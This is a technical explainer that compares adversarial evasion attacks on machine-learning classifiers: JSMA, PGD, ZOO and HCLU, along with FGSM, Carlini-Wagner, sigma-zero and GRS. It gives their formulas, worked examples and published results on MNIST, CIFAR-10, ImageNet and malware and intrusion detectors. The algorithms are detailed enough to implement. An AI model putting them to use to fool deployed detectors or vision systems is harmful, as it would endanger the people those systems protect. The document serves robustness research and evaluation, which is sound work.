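# Four evasion attacks compared: saliency maps (JSMA), projected gradient descent (PGD), zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) and high-confidence low-uncertainty examples (HCLU)

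## What is an evasion attack, and what does the attacker need to know?

An evasion attack changes an input to make a trained machine learning model give a wrong output. The attacker might alter a few pixels of a photograph or some bytes of a malicious program, but does not alter the model. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places evasion attacks at the deployment stage, after training, and separates them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An adversarial example must stay close to the original input by some measure of distance. Without this condition, replacing the input with a picture of a cat would count as an attack that makes a classifier output "cat".

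*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a stop sign. The paper introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Projected gradient descent (PGD), zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) and the high-confidence low-uncertainty attack (HCLU) came later. The four attacks differ considerably in what the attacker must know about the model.

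### Classifiers and their derivatives

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers called features, and returns a probability for each of m classes. For a greyscale image the features are pixel intensities, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier in two stages. The first stage, Z(x), computes one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. The second stage is the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1:

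F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

If the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class, with a confidence of 0.67.

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise it.

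An attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓ loss, to decide how to change the input. The gradient has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises when that feature alone increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input feature, with m rows for the outputs and n columns for the features. For a classifier of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images, the gradient of the loss has 784 entries and the Jacobian has 7,840. Attacks that need the whole Jacobian, such as JSMA, therefore require more computation, a point that *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes as largely overlooked.

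The chain rule connects the two. For cross-entropy,

∇ₓ loss = Σⱼ F(x)ⱼ ∇Z(x)ⱼ − ∇Z(x)ᵧ

where ∇Z(x)ⱼ is the row of the logits' Jacobian for class j. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, the sum is nearly equal to the term after the minus sign, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. The logits may be just as sensitive to the input as before. This is one reason why some attacks work on logits and leave the loss aside.

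### How large is a change?

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the original. Researchers commonly measure it in three ways. L0 size is the number of features that change, L2 size is the Euclidean length of δ, and L∞ size is the largest change to any one feature. Take an input with the three features (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and two ways of altering it:

| Altered input | Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
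|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

The upper perturbation is smaller by L0 and L2, and the lower one is smaller by L∞, so which is smaller depends on the measure. Carlini and Wagner decline to pick a best measure because none matches human judgments of similarity perfectly. For data other than images, human perception may not be relevant, and it is more useful to ask which features an attacker could actually change.

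### What the attacker wants

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The choice of target has a large effect on the size of the perturbation. In one of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, which used the same model and attack throughout, the average L2 size of a successful perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest target for each image, 3.47 for a target chosen at random and 6.03 for the hardest target. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong class.

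Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. Jha (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sets out both versions of the problem. A fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can within a limit ε:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving a wrong class (or the target class t)

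Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks measure results in different units. A fixed-budget attack yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal at that ε. The defender's version of this result is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each input, and it often succeeds on every input if large enough perturbations are allowed. A minimum-norm attack with 100% success is therefore not necessarily stronger than a fixed-budget attack with 80%. Comparing them requires counting how many of the minimum-norm examples fit inside the same budget.

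### What the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. NIST uses a broader definition that includes knowledge of the training data, but gradient-based attacks do not need that data. Papernot and colleagues note that JSMA requires only the network's architecture and weights. Few real attackers know even these. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

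An attacker with black-box access can only query the model, which means submitting an input and reading the output. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the model returns a confidence score for every class, as some image-recognition services do. A service that returns only the name of the top class reveals much less, because a small change to the input usually doesn't change the name. The paper also describes a "no-box" setting, in which the attacker cannot query the model at all. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

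### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by ε, up if the gradient is positive and down if it is negative. For a targeted attack, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the same formula with a minus sign and the loss for the target class. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range, so that no pixel is brighter than white.

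The formula gives the perturbation that would be worst if the model were linear. Adding a perturbation δ to the input x changes a linear score w·x by w·δ. If no feature may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and δ = ε·sign(w) achieves it. That sum grows with the number of features. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by 3.92 even though no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

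Goodfellow and colleagues found that real networks were close enough to linear for this to work. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a maxout network (a type of neural network in use at the time) one of 89.4%. These were undefended models from 2014, and the budget was generous, since the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

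FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where the loss rises in the same direction everywhere. In a network the slope changes as the input moves, and one step can miss. Suppose that near some input the loss changes by

δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂

and the budget is ε = 0.3. At the starting point both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves both features up by 0.3, and the loss rises by 0.15. Moving the first feature up and the second one down would have raised it by 0.45. An attacker who moved both features by only 0.1 and then computed the gradient again would find that the slope for the second feature had changed sign. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be "fast, rather than optimal". Repeated steps usually expose more weaknesses than one step does, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) gives this as the reason why studies often treat PGD as the stronger white-box reference.

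### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Minimum-norm attacks face a difficulty that FGSM avoids. The condition "the model predicts class t" is either true or false, and gradient descent cannot follow a condition that jumps. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty that falls smoothly as the input approaches the target class. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

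The inner part of f is the logit gap, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the second class as target, the gap is 1. If the perturbation changes the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0, the gap is −0.3 and the attack has succeeded. The outer maximum makes f a hinge, so once the gap reaches −κ, the penalty stops falling and the search can only reduce the distance term. With κ = 0, any success is enough, while a larger κ makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by κ. For an untargeted attack, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a paper documenting an open-source Python library of attacks and defences, replaces the target with the correct class and reverses the sign of the gap.

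The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. In an MNIST test with c between 0.01 and 100, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their evaluation, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

They chose the logits after trying seven versions of f. The most direct comparison is between two hinges that differ only in whether they use the probabilities or the logits. With random targets on MNIST and the same method of keeping pixels in range, the probability version succeeded on 44% of images and the logit version on all of them. This fits the algebra above, in which a confident softmax flattens the gradient.

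ZOO reuses this objective and estimates its gradient from queries. HCLU has its own objective, but *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) compares it with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack at κ = 0.7. Here κ is a lead in logits, though it is easy to misread as a probability. In a two-class softmax model, a lead of 0.7 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.67. HCLU requires a confidence of 0.95, which would take a lead of about 2.9, so by the published formula the baseline's target was considerably easier to reach.

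### Transfer

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can use a transfer attack. The attacker trains or obtains a surrogate model, makes adversarial examples on it with any white-box attack, and submits them to the target in the hope that they fool it too. Querying the target can help the attacker train a surrogate that resembles it, but is not strictly necessary.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two maxout networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples made against the model as it learns. FGSM examples made on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the ordinary one. Those made on the ordinary network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from FGSM examples made directly on it. This is odd because examples made using the target model's own gradients would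 be expected to work better than examples made on another model. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites later work that found the same pattern and attributed it to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

The strongest white-box attack does not always transfer best. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that, in malware detection, FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD when the surrogate was a neural network and the target was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The paper's explanation is that PGD fits its perturbation too closely to the surrogate, while FGSM's cruder single step finds a direction that works against both models. This result covers one pairing of model types and may not hold for others, but it shows that success on the surrogate and success on the target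 need separate measurements.

### The four attacks and the library that offers them

Papernot and colleagues posted JSMA, the oldest of the four attacks, in November 2015. Madry, Makelov and colleagues followed with PGD in June 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018. Chen and colleagues posted ZOO in August 2017 and presented it that November at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. HCLU came last, in December 2018, when Grosse and colleagues asked whether a model's uncertainty estimates would reveal adversarial examples. They built the attack for a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

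| Attack | What the attacker needs | Size measured | Type of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | White-box access, including the full Jacobian | L0 | Adds changes until it succeeds or reaches a cap on features |
| PGD | White-box access to the gradient of the loss | Usually L∞ | Fixed-budget |
| ZOO | Queries that return class scores | L2 | Minimum-norm |
| HCLU | White-box access to a Gaussian process classifier | L2 | Minimum-norm, with conditions on confidence and uncertainty |

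The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation for its *art.attacks.evasion* module lists all four attacks under a common interface. A researcher who has set up one can add another with a few lines of code if the model is a suitable type, which is one reason the attacks appear together in studies. For example, in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) ran eight attacks, including JSMA, PGD and ZOO, on network intrusion detection systems. HCLU is used less often, probably because the toolbox's version accepts only a Gaussian process classifier.

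A library's default settings can differ greatly from those in the original papers. By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs ZOO for 10 iterations with a single binary search step for c. Its HCLU default allows uncertainty to rise to 100 times the original value, whereas the formulation in Grosse and colleagues' paper allows no rise. A study that reports only the names of the attack and the library therefore omits much of what a reader needs to interpret the result.

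## How does the Jacobian-based saliency map attack choose which features to change?

JSMA is a targeted attack that tries to change as few features as possible. In each round it uses the Jacobian to score the features, changes the best of them by a large amount, and checks whether the model now predicts the target class.

Papernot and colleagues introduce the idea with a very small network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. At the input (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. At (1, 0.43) it outputs 0.95, although the second input still rounds to 0 and so the correct answer is still 0. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input peaks sharply in this region and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker who can compute the derivative can therefore find where a small change will have a large effect.

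### One round of the attack

Let t be the target class. For each feature i, JSMA reduces the Jacobian to two numbers:

aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

The first is the rate at which the target's output rises when feature i increases. The second is the combined rate for all the other classes. An attacker who plans to increase features wants aᵢ to be positive and bᵢ to be negative, and the increasing saliency map scores each feature accordingly:

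S⁺(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, otherwise 0

The decreasing map reverses both signs, because lowering a feature has the opposite effect:

S⁻(i) = |aᵢ| · bᵢ if aᵢ ≤ 0 and bᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

In its basic form, the attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score every feature that is still in the search.
3. Change the feature with the highest score by θ, which is positive for the increasing map and negative for the decreasing one.
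4. Remove the feature from the search if it has reached the end of its range.
5. Stop if the model predicts the target class, if the number of changed features has reached the limit Υ, or if no features remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

Because the score multiplies aᵢ by |bᵢ|, the map favours features that both raise the target class's output and lower the combined output of the other classes. A feature with aᵢ = 10 and bᵢ = 0 scores 0, while one with aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = −1 scores 1, although the first would raise the target's output far more.

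For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, the full range from black to white, so each selected pixel turns white in one step and is then removed from the search. They had found that smaller steps increased the number of pixels changed, which they wanted to keep low. They describe the procedure as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". A pixel stays white even if a later change makes it unnecessary, so the attack can change more pixels than it needs to.

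### Why JSMA scores pairs of features

Very few single pixels meet both sign conditions. The version that Papernot and colleagues actually ran therefore scores pairs. It adds up the two values of a and the two values of b, applies the sign conditions to the sums, and changes both pixels of the best pair. Their example shows how one pixel can make up for a flaw in the other:

| | a (target) | b (other classes) | Score |
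|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because the other classes rise |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because the target falls |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

Either pixel would have been a reasonable choice by itself. Raising pixel 1 increases the target's output relative to the total of the others at a rate of 4.9, and raising pixel 2 does so at a rate of 5.5. The sign conditions reject both, though searching over pairs recovers some of the useful changes that these conditions rule out for single pixels.

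Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation for large inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs, which a computer can score quickly. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second for each adversarial example. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 features, counting each colour channel separately, and about 36 billion pairs, all of which JSMA would have to score in every round. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ per round, or about 69 billion, which is roughly the number of pairs if each is counted in both orders. This is why they could not run JSMA on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they scored single features instead of pairs, the success rate fell sharply.

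### Logits or probabilities?

The formulas above use the logits. Papernot and colleagues first define the maps on the network's final outputs, the softmax probabilities, and there the scores behave quite differently. Probabilities always add up to 1, so a change in a feature cannot alter their total:

Σⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0, and therefore bᵢ = −aᵢ

Whenever the target's derivative is positive, the other classes' derivatives sum to its negative, so the second condition adds nothing to the first and the score is aᵢ². The numbers in the pixel example could not occur.

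The score of a pair becomes (aₚ + a_q)², so the best pair is the two features with the largest target derivatives. The attack can find them in one pass through the features, without searching over pairs. It also needs only the gradient of the target class's probability, not the full Jacobian. That gradient points in the same direction as the one a targeted FGSM attack would use, but FGSM moves every pixel a little according to the gradient's signs, while this version of JSMA moves two pixels to the limit of their range. Carlini and Wagner recorded both the logit and softmax versions as failing on ImageNet because the pair search took too much computation, but by this argument the softmax version did not need that search. The argument does not show whether the softmax version would have found small perturbations on ImageNet.

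The algebra also limits the usual argument for choosing features in pairs, because with softmax probabilities a feature that meets the first condition always meets the second, the one on the other classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, defines the maps on these probabilities but still argues that single features tend to fail the second condition.

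In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives one layer earlier, at the ten neurons that feed the softmax. They did this because the softmax varies so steeply that it produces extreme derivatives, and the saliency map then shows less accurately how the neurons respond to the input. They also point out that a rise in the target at this layer does not force the other classes down, so the map needs one condition on the target and another on the other classes.

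Using logits causes another problem, because JSMA adds up the other classes' derivatives as if they were equally important, although a class with a probability near zero poses no obstacle to the target. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA would not select this pixel, even though changing it would help. They found it "perhaps surprising" that the logit version works on ordinary networks at all.

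The measurements do not settle which version is better. In two studies, the softmax version changed fewer features than the logit version on MNIST, but the results conflict on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner found that the softmax version changed an average of 45 pixels on MNIST and 110 on CIFAR-10, against 56 and 58 for the logit version. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, used the easiest target for each image. Their softmax version changed 17.9 features on MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, against 52.0 and 42.2 for the logit version. The softmax version fails when a model is so confident that its derivatives round to zero, as happens under a defence called defensive distillation.

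### The original experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. They took 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network read each image as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. Of these, 97.10% succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The success rate was nearly the same for training images and new ones.

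The average hides large differences between digits. The digits 1 and 7 were hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This may be partly because the attack could only add white to a black background, and a 1 contains very little white. Papernot and colleagues found that a target tended to be harder to reach when a larger share of the entries in its first saliency map were zero.

Making pixels darker worked less well. Of 9,000 attempts with the decreasing map, 64.7% succeeded, changing 3.62% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. But the result seems to depend on the task. Wiyatno and Xu put no limit on the number of changes and allowed the easiest target for each image. Their decreasing attack, using softmax derivatives, succeeded on every MNIST image and changed 16.9 pixels on average, slightly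 fewer than their increasing attack.

In another test, Papernot and colleagues started from a completely black image and ran the attack towards each digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, a person could recognise the target in the result. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own L0 attack, which needs fewer pixels, and none of the digits were recognisable. Evidently the network can classify an image as the target digit without a recognisable shape, and JSMA had changed more pixels than necessary. Its recognisable results are therefore not good evidence that it finds the features that define a digit.

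An adversarial example should also keep its original meaning for people. Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants read 95.3% of unaltered images correctly. They read about 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more.

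The 14.29% threshold is less precise than it looks. In the main experiment, the attack's distortion limit of 14.5% allowed 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels, which is 14.29% of the image. The study grouped all distortions from 14.29% to 100% together, so it does not show where in that range people begin to misread the digits. Participants were also not asked whether an image looked altered. The results support the claim that most of the digits remained readable, but not that the changes were hard to notice.

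The size of each change also affected legibility. With θ between −0.7 and 0.7, participants read the altered digits about as well as the originals, but at −1 and 1 their accuracy fell to around 90%. The setting that changes the fewest pixels therefore does not produce the most legible digits, which is a limitation of using L0 size to measure changes to images.

### Removing the target and the direction

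The original attack requires the attacker to choose in advance a target class and whether to increase or decrease features. Wiyatno and Xu removed the need for a target class with a non-targeted version, which lowers the output of the correct class and stops when the model misclassifies the input. This version uses the correct class in place of the target and swaps the two saliency maps, so it increases the features selected by the map originally used for decreasing them.

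Maximal JSMA doesn't require the attacker to choose a target class or decide in advance whether to increase or decrease features. In each round, it scores every pair of features for every class, including the correct one, and changes the pair with the highest score. The signs of the derivatives determine whether the pair goes up or down. The attack also records past changes so that it doesn't raise a pixel in one round and lower it in the next.

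How much Maximal JSMA helps depends on the baseline. In one comparison, Wiyatno and Xu used classifiers they had trained to reproduce the probabilities of an earlier network, though this training made little difference to the attacks. On MNIST, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels and the original attack changed 17.9. On CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA did worse, changing 19.1 features compared with 15.5 for the original. The original had the advantage of using the easiest target for each image, which an attacker can find only by trying every target.

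*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports a much larger reduction, from 34.8 pixels to 14.9 on MNIST and from 34.7 features to 17.4 on CIFAR-10. Its figures for Maximal JSMA match those for Wiyatno and Xu's ordinary classifiers, but its baseline is higher, even though both papers describe the baseline as the easiest target for each image. The claim that Maximal JSMA halves the number of changes therefore depends on using the higher baseline. There is less doubt that the method is convenient for an attacker who accepts any error.

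### Weighting the scores

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, address the problem that JSMA treats all non-target classes alike. Suppose a model gives four classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, and the attacker's target is the second. Only the first class is more probable than the target. If raising a feature changes the four logits at rates of 3, 1, 0 and −10, JSMA computes a = 1 for the target and b = 3 + 0 − 10 = −7 for the other classes, and gives the feature a score of 7. But the −10 comes from the fourth class, whose probability is already 0, and the first class's logit rises faster than the target's.

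The derivative of the target's log probability shows the true effect:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ₜ Fⱼ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

Here it equals 0.51 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.99. Raising the feature would make the target less likely.

Weighted JSMA multiplies each of the other classes' derivatives by that class's probability before adding them up. In the example, b becomes 1.5, and the attack rejects the feature. With this weighting, changing any feature that meets the sign conditions is guaranteed to raise the target's probability, at least if the change is small. The softmax version of JSMA ranks features by the derivative of the target's probability. Weighted JSMA lies between the two earlier versions because it uses the softmax's weights but keeps the product of two terms.

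Taylor JSMA adds a second correction by multiplying each derivative by how far the feature can still move, which the original score ignores. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so a derivative of 5 gives an estimated increase of 0.5 in the output, while a black pixel with a derivative of 2 gives an estimated increase of 2. The algorithm Papernot and colleagues published even includes pixels that are already white in its initial search, although increasing them does nothing.

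Combey and colleagues tested the three attacks on every wrong class for each test image that their classifiers recognised correctly. The counts of changed features cover successful attempts only:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
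| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

These counts probably understate the improvement, because the variants succeed on harder cases, which tend to need more changes, and JSMA's average leaves those cases out. The variants also finish in fewer rounds. Taylor JSMA took 2,797 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time, compared with 3,964 seconds for JSMA. But when Combey and colleagues processed the images in one large batch, all three attacks took about 250 seconds.

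Combey and colleagues traced JSMA's lower success rate here, 87% against 97% in the original paper, to their classifier. Their LeNet was more accurate than the original, at 99.49% on the test set. When they trained a second LeNet with 98.94% accuracy, close to the original's, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and the variants in more than 99.5%, so most of the variants' advantage disappeared. JSMA's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the model attacked.

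The corrections also improved the untargeted versions. On German road signs in 43 classes, the Taylor scores raised the untargeted attack's success rate from 91.35% to 96.87% and made the attack more than five times faster. Weighted Maximal JSMA reached 99.37% and changed 15.52 features on average. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 13.56 on average but took about 41 times as long.

### From adding pixels to removing them

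JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to the set, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and then removes pixels from the set. It first finds an adversarial example with the L2 attack. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel, and permanently restores the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value. The attack repeats these steps until the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. Because it evaluates each pixel using a complete adversarial example, it can discard changes that JSMA would have kept. It also doesn't need to search over pairs of pixels, and it succeeded on ImageNet.

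Newer attacks avoid removing pixels one by one. L0 size is hard to minimise with gradients because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

L0 size ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can gradually push small changes towards zero. The attack minimises this sum together with a penalty based on the logit gap. After each step, it sets every change below a threshold to exactly zero. While the input fools the model, the threshold rises and forces more features back to their original values. When the input fails to fool the model, the threshold falls. The attack can restore a feature and change it again later, which JSMA's search does not allow.

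Cinà, Villani and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 models. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero's median perturbation changed 11 of 3,072 values. The closest competitor, which has to start from an input the model already misclassifies, changed 16. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet. On a standard ImageNet model, σ-zero changed a median of 5 values and took a little over a second per image.

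The 11 attacks did not include JSMA or Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, so the old results cannot be linked to the new ones through a series of comparisons. The closest available comparison is on MNIST, where σ-zero changed a median of 16 pixels on one adversarially trained network and 9 on another, while Wiyatno and Xu's JSMA changed an average of 17.9 with the easiest target on an undefended network. This suggests that σ-zero is the stronger attack, but the networks differ, and training against L2 and L∞ perturbations does not necessarily protect a model from sparse ones.

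In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on forward and backward passes, and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. According to the σ-zero paper, σ-zero ranked well ahead of the other L0 attacks in that benchmark.

### Values, pixels and groups

σ-zero counts each colour channel separately, as JSMA does. An attacker who can repaint a pixel will usually be able to change all three channels, and *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers an attack that can minimise the number of values, pixels or groups of pixels, again with a smoothed L0 size. The choice can affect which attack appears strongest.

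*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) sets the budget in advance as a number of whole pixels. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), keeps a set of k changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. GRS uses the gradient to make some swaps more likely, but keeps a swap only if a new forward pass shows that the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. With a budget of 20 pixels on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero left between 19% and 37% of the images correctly classified, and GRS left between 3% and 12%. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, the gap was smaller, and the difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant on two of the five models.

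σ-zero had beaten other fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons in its own paper. Part of the explanation may be that an attack can save values by altering one channel in each of many pixels, which is costly when the budget counts pixels. The number of steps also differed, with 1,000 in the main σ-zero experiments and 10,000 in the later ones.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* mentions JSMA only as an early greedy method and does not test it, but its measurements are directly relevant to JSMA's rule for choosing pixels. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, while JSMA with θ = 1 moves a pixel across its whole range. On ImageNet models, the rank correlation between the gain that the gradient predicted from adding a pixel and the actual gain was only 0.06 to 0.12. On two robust models, the top 0.1% of candidate pixels increased the correct class's lead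 on average, although the gradient predicted that they would reduce it. GRS left 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified when it accepted every proposed swap without checking the loss. JSMA always takes the top-ranked candidate and never checks whether the change helped. This was good enough on MNIST, where 32 pixels were usually sufficient, but these results suggest that JSMA's ranking would be a poor guide on larger images even if the pair search required no computation.

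## How does projected gradient descent search for an adversarial input?

PGD raises a model's loss in many small steps while keeping the perturbation within a fixed budget. Like JSMA, it needs white-box access. JSMA moves a pixel a long way based on one derivative, whereas PGD moves every pixel a little and computes the gradient again at the new point, so it can later move a pixel back.

### The attack as half of a larger problem

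Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe attack and defence as two halves of one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over the data, and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation in S. Statisticians have studied min-max problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

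If we could compute the inner maximum, it could guarantee that an image is safe from every attack within the budget. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the model gives the correct class a probability above one half, so if the worst-case loss is below 0.69, no attack within the budget can make the model misclassify the image. But the loss of a neural network can have many peaks within the budget, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), points out that PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest one. The loss that PGD reaches is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true figure.

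### One step of the attack

The attacker chooses a step size α, usually smaller than the budget ε, and a number of steps. For an L∞ budget, each step computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵗ, y)) ) )

where xᵗ is the altered input after t steps. The formula combines four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
2. Move each feature by α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
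3. Project the result back into the budget (the operation Π). Under an L∞ budget, any feature that is now more than ε from its original value returns to that limit.
4. Clip every feature to the valid range.

PGD must take the gradient at the current input, but Mądry and colleagues' printed formula does not show this. Read literally, the formula would repeat FGSM's direction at every step. *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper documenting a library of attacks for PyTorch, gives the formula with the gradient taken at the current input.

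Take two pixels with values of 0.20 and 0.95, a budget of ε = 0.1 and a step size of α = 0.04, and suppose that both gradients stay positive throughout:

| Step | After moving by α | After projecting and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.24, 0.99) | (0.24, 0.99) |
| 2 | (0.28, 1.03) | (0.28, 1.00) |
| 3 | (0.32, 1.04) | (0.30, 1.00) |

The budget stops the first pixel at 0.30, since 0.32 would be 0.12 from its original value. The second pixel stops at 1.00, the top of the valid range, although the budget would have let it reach 1.05.

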